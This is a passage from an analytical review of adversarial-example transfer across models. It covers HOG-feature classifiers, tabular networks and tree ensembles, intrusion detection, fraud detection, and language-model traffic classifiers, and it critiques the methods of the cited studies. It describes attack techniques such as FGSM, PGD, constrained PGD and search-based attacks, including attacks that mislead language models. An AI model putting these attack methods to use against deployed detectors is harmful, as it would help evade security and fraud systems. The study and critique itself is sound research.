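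Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother but less aligned with the targets, and transfer fell. The input-gradient penalty gave smoother networks than sharpness-aware minimisation, yet it transferred worse in 11 of 12 untargeted tests on CIFAR-10 and better in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothness and alignment trade off against each other, which weakens the 2019 finding that less complex surrogates transfer better. Adversarial training showed the same trade-off. Training with a small perturbation budget improved the surrogate, while a large budget kept reducing alignment after smoothness stopped improving.

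The 2019 advice still holds in a narrower form, since most of the gradient penalties beat standard training. On the 8s and 9s, a stronger penalty improved both smoothness and alignment. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports a similar result for networks. After a surrogate was trained to agree with a second model, it had smaller input gradients and a flatter loss around the adversarial examples, and the examples made on it transferred better.

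*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) made adversarial examples with nine attack methods on several image networks and found that examples with a larger gradient on the target transferred better. The study presents this as agreeing with the 2019 result of Demontis and colleagues, but they averaged the gradient over unaltered images, while the 2022 study measured it for the adversarial examples. With the usual softmax loss, the gradient is close to zero when a model is confident and right, and grows when the model is wrong. An example that fools the target will therefore tend to have a large gradient there, regardless of why it succeeded.

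Alignment is also hard to measure. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the surrogate's and target's gradients may drift further apart after the first few steps of an iterated attack. If they do, the cosine similarity between them at the unaltered image overstates how well the whole attack will transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues object that cosine similarity treats every pixel as active, although networks trained for robustness have gradients close to zero on many pixels and in effect ignore them.

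*FlyHack* (2026) gives an example in which gradient alignment and transfer rank models differently. The study compared 50 networks modelled on the wiring of the fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. The average gradient cosine was 0.14 among the fly models and −0.08 among convolutional networks of the same size. When each perturbation was scaled to the surrogate's own threshold, the fly models had a lower transfer rate than the convolutional networks (0.15 against 0.29). At a fixed perturbation budget, they had a higher one (0.61 against 0.50). The convolutional comparison uses only six ordered pairs per condition, so the study reports the rates only as descriptive. The reversal still shows that a ranking by transfer can depend on how the perturbation's size is set, which the gradient cosine does not measure.

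## A deep network's adversarial images against classifiers with hand-designed features

Gradient alignment compares two models pixel by pixel, which makes sense when both take pixels as input. Before deep networks became standard, many image classifiers took hand-designed features instead. Engineers chose a formula that turned each image into a list of features, then trained a classical learner on them. One of the best-known formulas is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs popularised in 2005 for finding pedestrians in photographs. The gradients in HOG are changes in brightness from one part of an image to the next, not gradients of a loss.

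### From pixels to counts of edges

To compute the histograms, a program first subtracts the brightness of each pixel's left neighbour from that of its right neighbour, which gives $g_x$, and does the same vertically for $g_y$. The strength of the edge at that pixel is $\sqrt{g_x^2 + g_y^2}$, and the ratio $g_y / g_x$ gives its direction. The program then divides the image into small square cells. In each cell, every pixel adds its edge strength to one of a few bins, each covering a range of directions. Finally, the program groups neighbouring cells into blocks and divides each block's combined histogram $v$ by its length:

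$$v' = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert_2^2 + e^2}}$$

where $e$ is a small constant. This step reduces the effect of lighting and contrast. An image of 64 by 64 pixels, with cells 8 pixels wide, six directions and one cell per block, becomes a list of 384 numbers.

Histograms of edge directions can be expected to block small perturbations because they discard each edge's exact position within its cell and group directions so coarsely that a slight rotation usually changes little. *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (2023) uses such histograms in the expectation that they will make a classifier more robust to noisy and irrelevant data, and tests it on FGSM images.

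Strong edges survive. Suppose $g_x$ is 100 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 and $g_y$ is 0. A budget of 4/255 can change each difference by at most 8, for example to 92 and 8, which turns the gradient's direction by only 5 degrees and reduces its strength by 8%. In a smooth area where $g_x$ is 6 and $g_y$ is 0, the same changes give −2 and 8, so the direction turns by more than 100 degrees and the strength rises. A perturbation that barely affects the outline of a car can therefore greatly change the histogram of the sky behind it.

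Normalisation makes this worse when each block contains a single cell, because it rescales the sky's histogram to the same length as the car's. In a larger block, the divisor also includes any strong edges near the sky, so the sky's false edges stay small.

### Eight histogram settings on CIFAR-10

A January 2026 study tested whether the histograms protect a classifier. The researchers made FGSM and PGD examples from CIFAR-10 photographs, with VGG16 as the surrogate. They converted the clean and perturbed images to histograms and trained five learners on the clean histograms only. The feature counts match images of 64 by 64 pixels, so the researchers must have enlarged the original 32 by 32 photographs.

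The targets were a three-nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree of depth 10, a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and a network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. Both SVMs used the histograms after principal component analysis had reduced them. Each table entry gives accuracy in per cent on clean, FGSM and PGD images, in that order.

| Cell width, directions, cells per block | Budget | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Shallow network |
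|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels, 6, 1 | 4/255 | 54.3 / 30.4 / 37.0 | 35.2 / 20.8 / 23.4 | 42.0 / 27.4 / 32.5 | 74.3 / 31.0 / 43.2 | 48.5 / 28.0 / 34.9 |
| 6 pixels, 6, 1 | 4/255 | 52.5 / 33.6 / 38.6 | 33.0 / 18.5 / 21.1 | 42.7 / 25.4 / 31.5 | 78.0 / 31.9 / 45.4 | 49.2 / 30.9 / 35.9 |
| 10 pixels, 6, 1 | 4/255 | 58.6 / 32.4 / 41.0 | 37.1 / 23.1 / 25.6 | 37.4 / 28.2 / 31.5 | 68.8 / 33.3 / 43.4 | 47.9 / 32.9 / 38.8 |
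| 8 pixels, 6, 2 × 2 | 4/255 | 64.7 / 46.3 / 53.1 | 39.4 / 22.1 / 25.6 | 49.1 / 33.8 / 40.9 | 84.8 / 47.7 / 63.2 | 61.2 / 40.0 / 48.2 |
| 8 pixels, 6, 3 × 3 | 4/255 | 71.6 / 59.7 / 65.2 | 41.2 / 20.2 / 24.7 | 49.7 / 36.1 / 42.8 | 86.2 / 59.8 / 73.0 | 64.8 / 45.2 / 53.2 |
| 8 pixels, 9, 1 | 4/255 | 55.2 / 32.9 / 39.0 | 35.6 / 21.2 / 23.5 | 45.1 / 28.4 / 34.3 | 79.3 / 36.8 / 48.3 | 48.5 / 31.4 / 36.5 |
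| 8 pixels, 3, 1 | 4/255 | 55.8 / 24.7 / 34.7 | 34.7 / 20.8 / 23.5 | 30.2 / 22.8 / 25.0 | 60.1 / 28.4 / 37.0 | 37.7 / 25.6 / 30.0 |
| 8 pixels, 6, 1 | 8/255 | 54.3 / 13.9 / 25.9 | 35.2 / 14.9 / 20.0 | 41.2 / 17.7 / 27.2 | 74.3 / 13.2 / 25.8 | 42.0 / 17.8 / 28.8 |

The main claim is that every classifier lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of its clean accuracy, where a fall from 50% to 25% counts as a 50% loss. This range matches the table, but only for FGSM at a budget of 4/255. The low end is nearest neighbours with 3 by 3 blocks, and the high end is the RBF SVM with 6-pixel cells. Under PGD at the same budget, the losses ran from 8.9% to 41.9%. Under FGSM at 8/255, the RBF SVM lost 82%.

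Some of the differences between settings may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each experiment once. The top and bottom rows use the same histogram settings, so their clean accuracies should be equal, but for the shallow network they differ by 6.5 points.

### Clean accuracy on images already seen

The clean accuracies are also higher than these classifiers would reach on new photographs. The researchers chose settings such as tree depth by cross-validation, which trains a model on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. The cross-validation results for 8-pixel cells, six directions and single-cell blocks differ greatly from the clean accuracies they later report for the same histograms.

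| Target | Clean images held out in cross-validation | Clean images in the main results | FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| RBF SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The likely reason is that the main results measure accuracy on the training images. The researchers refer to test sets, but they trained the final models on all the data, and their written procedure fits and scores each model on the same clean histograms. The 90% clean accuracy they report for AlexNet, a network used for comparison, is its training accuracy; its test accuracy was 84%.

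Testing on stored images matters most for nearest neighbours, because a stored image is its own closest neighbour and so starts with one of the three votes for the correct class. The attack can remove this advantage just by moving the image's histogram away from the stored original. After FGSM, the classifier was right on 30.4% of images, compared with 26.9% of clean images it hadn't stored. Losing this advantage could therefore explain its entire drop in accuracy, and most of the RBF SVM's. The accuracy of either classifier on new images under attack is unknown.

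The linear SVM did almost equally well on seen and unseen images, so its results are the most reliable. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, FGSM removed between 24% and 41% of its accuracy, depending on the histogram settings. A network's adversarial images can therefore substantially reduce the accuracy of a classical learner that uses hand-designed features.

### No noise control

The researchers compared only clean, FGSM and PGD images, with no random-noise control, so the loss may still have little to do with VGG16's gradient. A noise control is particularly important for histograms of edges. Suppose each pixel in a uniform patch moves up or down by 4 at random. The left and right neighbours then differ by 8 half the time, and so do the upper and lower ones. About three quarters of the pixels therefore acquire a false edge from random noise alone.

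Zhu et al. (2022), in *Wasserstein Image Local Analysis*, added increasing Gaussian noise to an image patch and found that its histogram lost its main direction until all bins were about equal. Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, measured how noise affects classification with linear SVMs, using single-cell blocks as in most of the 2026 settings. SVMs trained on clean photographs did worse as the noise increased. Retraining them on equally noisy images recovered only part of the loss, so the noise had also made the classes harder to separate. The study's weakest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels, compared with 4 levels for the main attack, so its results don't show how much of the 2026 losses noise alone would cause.

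The size of the perturbation is also in doubt. To show that the changes were hard to see, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between original and perturbed images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and found averages of 0.831 for FGSM and 0.832 for PGD. But a change of at most 8 levels per pixel can lower the cosine to 0.831 only if the image is nearly black, with a root-mean-square brightness of about 14 out of 255. Ordinary photographs would score above 0.99. Either the changes were larger than stated, the two sets of images differed in some other way, or the researchers computed the similarity on something other than raw pixel values. Either of the first two explanations would make the accuracy losses harder to interpret.

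### AlexNet as the only baseline

The researchers describe the losses as comparable to those from transfer between networks. They cite AlexNet, whose accuracy fell from 90% to about 77% on VGG16's FGSM images, a relative loss of 14.4%. With 3 by 3 blocks, the losses were 16.6% for nearest neighbours, 30.3% for the shallow network and 30.7% for the RBF SVM. The comparison leaves out the decision tree, which lost 51% with the same blocks.

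AlexNet is not a matched baseline because its clean accuracy was much higher than that of most other targets, and the same drop in points is a larger relative loss for a weaker classifier. Nearest neighbours lost 11.9 points with these blocks and AlexNet lost about 13, but AlexNet's relative loss was smaller.

Results on AlexNet alone also can't show how well VGG16's examples transfer to networks in general. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet and found that examples made on VGG networks consistently transferred very well. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports average success rates of 51% to 90%, depending on the budget, for improved two-step attacks between networks on CIFAR-10. These attacks were designed to transfer, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that other networks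 could have lost much more than AlexNet did. If so, the histograms might look protective by comparison.

### Why FGSM did more damage than PGD

FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in all 40 combinations of target and setting. The researchers say this reverses the usual order and suggest that PGD fits high-level features of VGG16 that the histograms discard, while FGSM damages the edges the histograms keep.

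But PGD usually does better than FGSM on the model its images were made for. It reduced VGG16's accuracy to about 1%, against 18% for FGSM. FGSM often transfers better between networks, as it did against AlexNet in the same study. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, describe this as a widely reported pattern and attribute part of it to perturbation size. An iterated attack with few steps changes the image by a smaller Euclidean distance because its steps partly cancel, and transfer rates in their tests rose closely with that distance. With enough steps, the iterated attack transferred better than FGSM.

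The same explanation could apply to histograms. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget, so it creates more false edges than an attack that leaves many pixels closer to their original values. If so, FGSM's advantage would be further evidence that its images transfer because of general distortion rather than features shared with the surrogate.

### Nearest neighbours lose their advantage, at least in part

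On raw pixels, Papernot and colleagues found in 2016 that the tree was the most vulnerable to other models' examples and nearest neighbours were among the most resistant. With histograms, the order depends on the block size and on how one counts errors. In three of the five single-cell settings at 4/255, nearest neighbours lost a larger share of their accuracy than the tree. With 3 by 3 blocks, the tree again lost more, 51% against 16.6% for nearest neighbours. Papernot and colleagues counted all errors on perturbed images. By that measure, the tree was the worst of the five targets in every setting at 4/255, and nearest neighbours always did better than the linear SVM.

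Much of the apparent reversal probably comes from scoring the classifiers on stored images, which doubled the nearest-neighbour classifier's clean accuracy, so its accuracy could fall further. But the histograms could also remove some protection. On raw pixels, a perturbation spread over many pixels rarely changes which stored image is closest. In the histograms, these scattered changes become a consistent shift, because false edges fill the empty bins of every smooth cell. A photograph with a plain background may then move closer to stored images with fine texture, whatever their class.

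Larger blocks would limit this shift near strong edges, which fits the better results with 3 by 3 blocks. The researchers instead attribute those results to larger blocks averaging out fine perturbations. Neither explanation has been tested, and a first step would be to measure the distances between clean and perturbed histograms.

### Does vulnerability depend on end-to-end training?

The researchers conclude from these results that image classifiers are inherently vulnerable, and that end-to-end training is not the cause. End-to-end training adjusts every stage of a model using the gradient of a single loss. The histogram classifiers are not trained this way, because a fixed formula computes their features.

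With 8-pixel cells and single-cell blocks, the shallow network lost 42% of its accuracy under FGSM, about the same as nearest neighbours (44%) and the tree (41%), although it was the only one of the three trained by gradient descent. This gives the conclusion some support, since the training method seems to have mattered little when the histograms were the same. However, the inflated clean accuracies make the similarity less informative.

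The broader conclusion doesn't follow because, without a noise control, the results can't show whether these classifiers share a weakness with VGG16 or fail under any small distortion. The evidence also comes from one surrogate and one dataset. It does show that replacing pixels with histograms of edges is not a reliable defence, since the linear SVM lost at least about a quarter of its accuracy in every setting.

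## Transfer between networks and tree ensembles on tabular data

Banks, hospitals and network operators classify table rows more often than images. Unlike the pixels of an image, the columns of a table can hold different kinds of values, such as an income, a yes-or-no flag and a date. Tree ensembles remain strong on such data. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that deep networks often match boosted trees there but rarely beat them. An attacker may therefore use a network as the surrogate for attacking a tree ensemble, or the reverse.

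### What counts as a small change to a row

In a table, what a change of a given size means depends on the column and on how the researcher scaled it, whereas a change of 8/255 means the same thing for every pixel in an image. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) scales every column of a network-traffic record to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 5% of the column's range. This can be several thousand bytes for a byte count, but it changes a yes-or-no flag by 0.05, to a value that no real record contains. Other studies measure changes in standard deviations or leave the columns unscaled, so budgets aren't comparable across studies.

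Columns also constrain one another. If an attacker adds bytes to a connection without adding packets, the average packet length has to rise too. Djilani and colleagues build such rules into the attack. They turn each rule $\omega_i$ into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it. For a rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total, for example, the penalty can be the excess. A version of PGD then takes steps of changing size $\eta_t$ that raise the loss and keep the penalties low:

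$$x^{t+1} = R\left(\Pi\left(x^t + \eta_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\left[L(x^t, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x^t, \omega_i)\right]\right)\right)\right)$$

The repair step, $R$, changes the row so that it obeys the rules again. After this gradient stage, a genetic search looks for rows that lower the probability of the correct class, stay close to the original and break no rules. The search uses only the model's output, so it also works on trees.

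An attacker cannot change some columns at all. Li sorts the columns of a traffic record into those the sender sets directly, such as the number of packets sent, those the sender can only influence, such as connection rates, and those the other end or the network determines, such as bytes received. The attack changes only the first group, which contains 20 of the 41 columns in one dataset and 25 of the 82 in another. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues worked within a similar limit by only adding keywords to PDF files.

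### Networks and tree ensembles in both directions

Djilani and colleagues tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are transformers pretrained on many synthetic tables. These models classify a new row without further training, using a context of labelled rows from the same task (up to 10,000 in these tests). The other models were a random forest, XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees) and five ordinary tabular networks trained on each task.

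The study used three datasets with two classes each. LCLD holds loan applications (28 columns, 9 rules), URL holds legitimate and phishing web addresses (63 columns, 14 rules), and WIDS holds records of intensive-care patients (186 columns, 31 rules). The budget was 0.5, and each attack ran with five random seeds. The table gives recall, the percentage of positive rows that the target still labels correctly, so a lower figure means more transfer. The averages over the five networks are calculated from the study's results and exclude each network's attack on itself.

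| Dataset | Examples made on | Random forest | XGBoost | Five networks, mean | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Unaltered rows | 64.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Loans | Five networks, mean | 23.8 | 26.8 | 34.8 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 9.2 (direct) | 22.7 |
| Loans | TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 50.2 | 26.0 | 10.1 (direct) |
| Loans | Random forest | 27.5 (direct) | 42.1 | 51.3 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
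| Loans | XGBoost | 39.2 | 10.3 (direct) | 46.6 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Web addresses | Unaltered rows | 95.9 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Web addresses | Five networks, mean | 80.5 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Web addresses | TabPFNv2 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 80.4 | 25.4 (direct) | 67.2 |
| Web addresses | TabICL | 86.5 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 67.9 | 20.3 (direct) |
| Web addresses | Random forest | 48.3 (direct) | 63.0 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
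| Web addresses | XGBoost | 78.8 | 16.3 (direct) | 81.1 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Hospital | Unaltered rows | 49.3 | 80.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Hospital | Five networks, mean | 37.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Hospital | TabPFNv2 | 29.0 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 30.8 (direct) | 61.0 |
| Hospital | TabICL | 27.7 | 56.7 | 69.6 | 46.2 | 30.5 (direct) |
| Hospital | Random forest | 11.0 (direct) | 72.3 | 74.5 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
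| Hospital | XGBoost | 33.6 | 35.7 (direct) | 70.2 | 50.4 | 58.8 |

Examples from the ordinary networks harmed the tree ensembles more than the ensembles' examples harmed the networks. On the loan data, the networks' examples removed about 60% of each ensemble's recall, while examples from the forest and XGBoost removed 24% and 31% of the networks' recall. The networks' examples also did more harm on the other two datasets, though the gap for the forest on web addresses was only two points. The 2016 matrix has the same asymmetry for single trees.

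Part of the asymmetry may come from the attack. Against trees, the attack uses only the search, which tries to keep the change small, so its examples may stop just past the tree ensemble's own boundary. The search also missed many weaknesses of the forest. On the loans, attacking the forest directly left its recall at 27.5%, but examples made on VIME, one of the five networks, cut it to 6.5%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this comparison as a test, since a direct attack is weak if a transfer attack beats it. The forest may therefore have been a poor surrogate on the loans only because the search built poor examples on it.

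In five of six comparisons, the foundation models were better surrogates for a tree ensemble than the other tree ensemble. Against XGBoost on the hospital data, their examples transferred better than those from any other surrogate. But on the loan data, four of the five ordinary networks were better surrogates for the ensembles than either foundation model. Transfer between TabPFNv2 and XGBoost was about equal in both directions on the loan and hospital data, where each model lost 52% and 29% of its recall, respectively, to the other's examples.

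A foundation model's weaknesses also depend on its context rows. When attacker and target both used TabPFNv2 with the same loan records as context, the attack left the target's recall at 9.2%. Recall was 32.6% when the attacker used a different sample of 10,000 records from the same training set, and 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the target's context. An attacker who has the same network but lacks the context may lose much of the benefit, although the exact context mattered much less on the hospital records.

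This is the most realistic test of transfer between networks and tree ensembles on tabular data because the attack obeys the data's rules, but the only control was the unaltered rows. Without a control that makes random changes under the same rules, one can't tell how much of the ensembles' drop in performance came from the networks' gradients. The recall figures also include rows that the target misclassified before the attack, which matters for the hospital forest because it had already missed half of the positive cases.

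Li's experiments tested transfer from a tree ensemble on five network-traffic datasets, with XGBoost as the surrogate. The targets were LightGBM (another boosted ensemble), a neural network with three hidden layers, and several large language models that receive each row as text. The rates are the share of rows that the target labelled correctly before the attack and misclassified after it.

| Dataset | LightGBM | Network | Language models, mean |
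|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 32.0% | 0.9% | 28.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 32.7% | 6.4% | 29.3% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 47.8% | 22.2% | 69.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 7.5% | 1.4% | 54.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 44.1% | 3.9% | 30.8% |

Adversarial examples from XGBoost hardly affected the ordinary network except on CIC-IDS-2018. Li attributes this to the difference between trees and networks, but the way the attack estimates a gradient may also contribute. The attack raises one column at a time by 0.001 and records how much XGBoost's loss changes. A boosted ensemble's output is constant between thresholds, so the estimate is zero unless the increase crosses one. The attack steps in the direction of the estimate's sign, so it doesn't move a column whose estimate is zero. Since it begins at a random point within the budget, many columns may keep their random starting values. A second attack, which sampled random changes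 about ten times as large to all the allowed columns at once, did better against LightGBM on all five datasets, as one would expect if the first attack often found no threshold.

Transfer from one tree ensemble to another varies widely between studies. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost models that detect intrusions, and report success rates of 89% to 100% between models trained on the same dataset. Across two datasets that shared only ten columns, the rates fell to 5% to 44%. Their attack uses only predicted labels. Such attacks usually start from a row that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, without a fixed budget. The changes may therefore have been larger than those of Djilani and colleagues. In that study, XGBoost kept 62% to 90% of its original recall on examples from the forest. The conference abstract by Patil, Pathak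 and colleagues doesn't give the size of the changes or mention a noise control.

### Why one step can beat ten

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* measures transfer from a network to a random forest on one dataset, a sample of the EMBER2018 collection of Windows program files. Each file is a row of 30 numbers, such as its size, its number of sections and the average of its byte counts. The forest classified 88.2% of the 1,195 test files correctly. The surrogate, a network with two small hidden layers trained on the forest's predictions, classified 74.0% correctly. The attack budget is measured in standard deviations per column, and the rates count every file that the forest misclassified after the attack.

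| Budget | FGSM | PGD, ten steps | Length of PGD's change relative to FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.77 |

The forest misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files. The smallest budget raised that error rate by only about 7 points for FGSM and 4 for PGD, while a budget of 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation per column, raised it by 34 and 24 points. FGSM's error rate then levelled off at about 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing on two equally common classes.

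The study attributes FGSM's better transfer to PGD overfitting the surrogate. PGD's many steps fit details of the surrogate's decision boundary that a forest doesn't share, while FGSM's single direction is more likely to reflect what both models learned. FGSM also transferred better than the iterated attack in Wang and colleagues' test between two image networks.

The malware results don't establish this explanation. Overfitting would give PGD a higher success rate on the surrogate, but the study's scores imply no difference between the attacks. The study divides the target's error rate by the surrogate's, and the published ratios imply a surrogate error rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget from 0.01 to 0.20. An attack should get stronger as its budget grows, so the study probably used one fixed number in all the divisions.

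PGD also made smaller changes, as iterated attacks on images often do. Its perturbations were on average 21% shorter than FGSM's in Euclidean length, so at a budget of 0.10 they were as long as FGSM's would be at 0.078. As a rough comparison at equal length, interpolating between FGSM's results at 0.075 and 0.10 gives a success rate of about 40%, against PGD's 36%. Length therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 9 points between the attacks at this budget. A forest should also be more sensitive than a network to whether a column moves the full distance, because its trees respond only when a column crosses a threshold.

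Li's results give some independent support to the idea that closely fitted attacks transfer badly. One of the attacks on XGBoost was greedy, repeatedly changing the single column that raised the surrogate's loss most. On RT-IoT2022, it misled the language models on 0.5% of rows on average, compared with 54% for the attack that could change all the allowed columns together. In ten tests on LightGBM and the ordinary network, the greedy attack did better than the other only against LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018, where LightGBM and XGBoost gave the same answer on 98% of rows. An attack fitted to the surrogate's particular thresholds can succeed when the target's thresholds are almost the same. But the greedy attack also changed fewer columns, so this comparison, too, does not separate the effect of the direction of change from the effect of its amount.

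The malware study did not include a noise control. Its altered rows also might not correspond to working programs, because the attack could give a file a fractional number of sections or set a flag to a value between 0 and 1. For this reason, the study reports its rates as an upper bound.

### Two collapses and what caused them

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report the steepest fall in accuracy. They trained a random forest on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million network connections in 12 classes, one harmless and the rest attacks. The forest classified 99.98% of the test rows correctly. They then tested it on adversarial examples made on a neural network with a perturbation budget of 0.01 standard deviations. They call this surrogate network convolutional, but it consists of six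 fully connected layers.

| Attack and budget | Surrogate's accuracy | Forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5% | 26.8% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 56.1% | 26.6% |
| FGSM, 0.10 | 49.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 26.9% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 0.10 | 28.7% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that forests are brittle and recommend the network. But the forest's errors depended little on whether the attack fooled the surrogate. At the smallest FGSM budget, the forest misclassified at least 68.7% of all rows while the surrogate still classified them correctly. Counting only examples that fooled the surrogate would have excluded nearly all of the forest's errors at that budget.

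The forest seems to have labeled almost every altered row harmless. At the smallest FGSM budget, its accuracy was 26.8% and its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, was 0.116. Harmless traffic made up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labeled every row harmless would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score of 0.114.

The collapse may come from the choice of columns, since the 30 columns include each connection's identifier and time stamp. If the researchers who recorded the traffic ran each kind of attack during its own period, time alone could nearly identify the class, and a forest could learn many fine thresholds on it. Raj and colleagues converted the identifier from text to a number. If a million identifiers became evenly spaced numbers, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move a row past about 2,900 of them. An intruder has no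 use for such a change, and the attack doesn't check that the altered row could occur. Retraining the forest without these two columns would show how much of the collapse depends on them.

A noise control would be useful here. Raj and colleagues describe adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the test rows, but report no accuracy for it. They rate the forest unsuitable when traffic shifts in this way or the mix of classes changes, which suggests that random noise may have hurt it badly as well. If so, the fall to 26.8% is weak evidence of transfer from the network. The result also comes from a single dataset.

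The second case used a classical learner as the surrogate. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made FGSM examples on a logistic regression that detects credit-card fraud and tested them on a random forest. Their one dataset has 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack made the logistic regression classify as legitimate 36 frauds in the test set that it had previously caught. The random forest also classified 34 of these 36 altered frauds (94%) as legitimate.

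This is the fooling rate, so it can't be compared directly with the malware study's 45%, which counts every altered file. It is also based on only 36 examples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 98%, and these may have been the easier frauds. The logistic regression's recall fell from 92% to 56% at a budget of 2.2 and stayed there at all larger budgets. FGSM lowers a linear model's score in proportion to the budget, so recall should have kept falling to zero. Rounding is a likely cause, because the computed gradient can be exactly zero when the model is almost certain of a fraud, and then the attack doesn't change the row.

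Fok and colleagues moved each column by 2.2 without scaling. Of the 30 columns, 28 are principal components, which summarise confidential details of the payment, and the other two are time and amount. A shift of 2.2 changes a payment's time by about two seconds or its amount by 2.20, which hardly matters. In one printed example, the same shift took a component from about 0 to −2.2. No one can tell whether a real payment could have these values, because the original details are secret. The study also had no random-noise control.

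The printed example suggests why the forest failed too. The attack moved all six of the components that were furthest from zero closer to it. Principal components average zero over the data used to compute them, and nearly all payments are legitimate, so the attack made the fraud look more ordinary in the columns where it stood out most. The forest probably depends on some of the same columns. This resembles the shift along the class averages that fooled several kinds of model on digits, but one row is weak evidence for the whole set.

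### Three surrogates against language models

Li also tested whether the choice of surrogate matters when the target is a language model. The language models receive each traffic record as a short text listing each column's name and value. Li made adversarial examples on XGBoost, a small neural network and logistic regression, and tested them on eight pairs of language model and dataset, covering all five datasets. The average success rates were 50.1% for XGBoost, 49.6% for the neural network and 50.5% for logistic regression.

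The surrogates differed more against individual models than on average. Against one model on RT-IoT2022, XGBoost's examples succeeded on 59.4% of rows and logistic regression's on 40.4%. On NSL-KDD, logistic regression did better against another model, by 42.2% to 30.3%. No surrogate was consistently best. Gradient alignment would suggest bigger gaps, since surrogates of different kinds and complexity usually differ in how well their directions transfer.

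Any change to the numbers may be enough to disturb a language model. Li compared adversarial examples made against XGBoost with random changes to the same columns under the same budget, the only control of this kind among these studies. On RT-IoT2022, the attack misled one language model on 60.7% of rows and random changes misled it on 45.2%. On HIKARI-2021, the figures were 12.6% and 8.9%. Random changes did about three quarters as much damage as the attack. When Li wrote the same records in JSON, random changes did at least as much damage as the attack. If most of the damage didn't depend on the direction of the changes, one would expect the three surrogates to have nearly equal averages, as they do.

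The perturbation budget also made little difference. On CIC-IDS-2018, the language models misclassified 70.9% of rows at a budget of 0.01 and 75.6% at 0.50. One reason may be that even a small numerical change, such as moving a packet count from 3 to 3.27, adds several characters to the text the model processes. Li also counts any reply that doesn't match a class label as an error, so some successful attacks may only have produced garbled replies.

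The attack changed only columns that the sender controls, but it didn't keep whole-number values as whole numbers or preserve the relations between columns. When Li rounded the altered counts on NSL-KDD, attack success fell in relative terms by 3.6% at a budget of 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 and above. The results at smaller budgets are therefore more believable.

Rounding the inputs affects tree ensembles and language models differently. When Li rounded the controllable columns to steps of 0.05 before classification, the success rate of XGBoost's examples against LightGBM fell from 14.8% to 5.9% on RT-IoT2022 and from 40.5% to 17.4% on HIKARI-2021. This fits the view that many of the changes affect a tree ensemble only because they move a column's value just past a threshold. Against a language model, the same rounding reduced the success rate by only 7% in relative terms on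 RT-IoT2022 and raised it by 14% on HIKARI-2021.

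## Whether transfer shows that models use the same features

Some of the errors on altered table rows came from crossed thresholds, not from anything the models had learned in common. Researchers still often take transfer as a sign that models share features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, makes the best-known argument for this view. It claims that models trained on the same kind of data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features for one model also reverses them for others.

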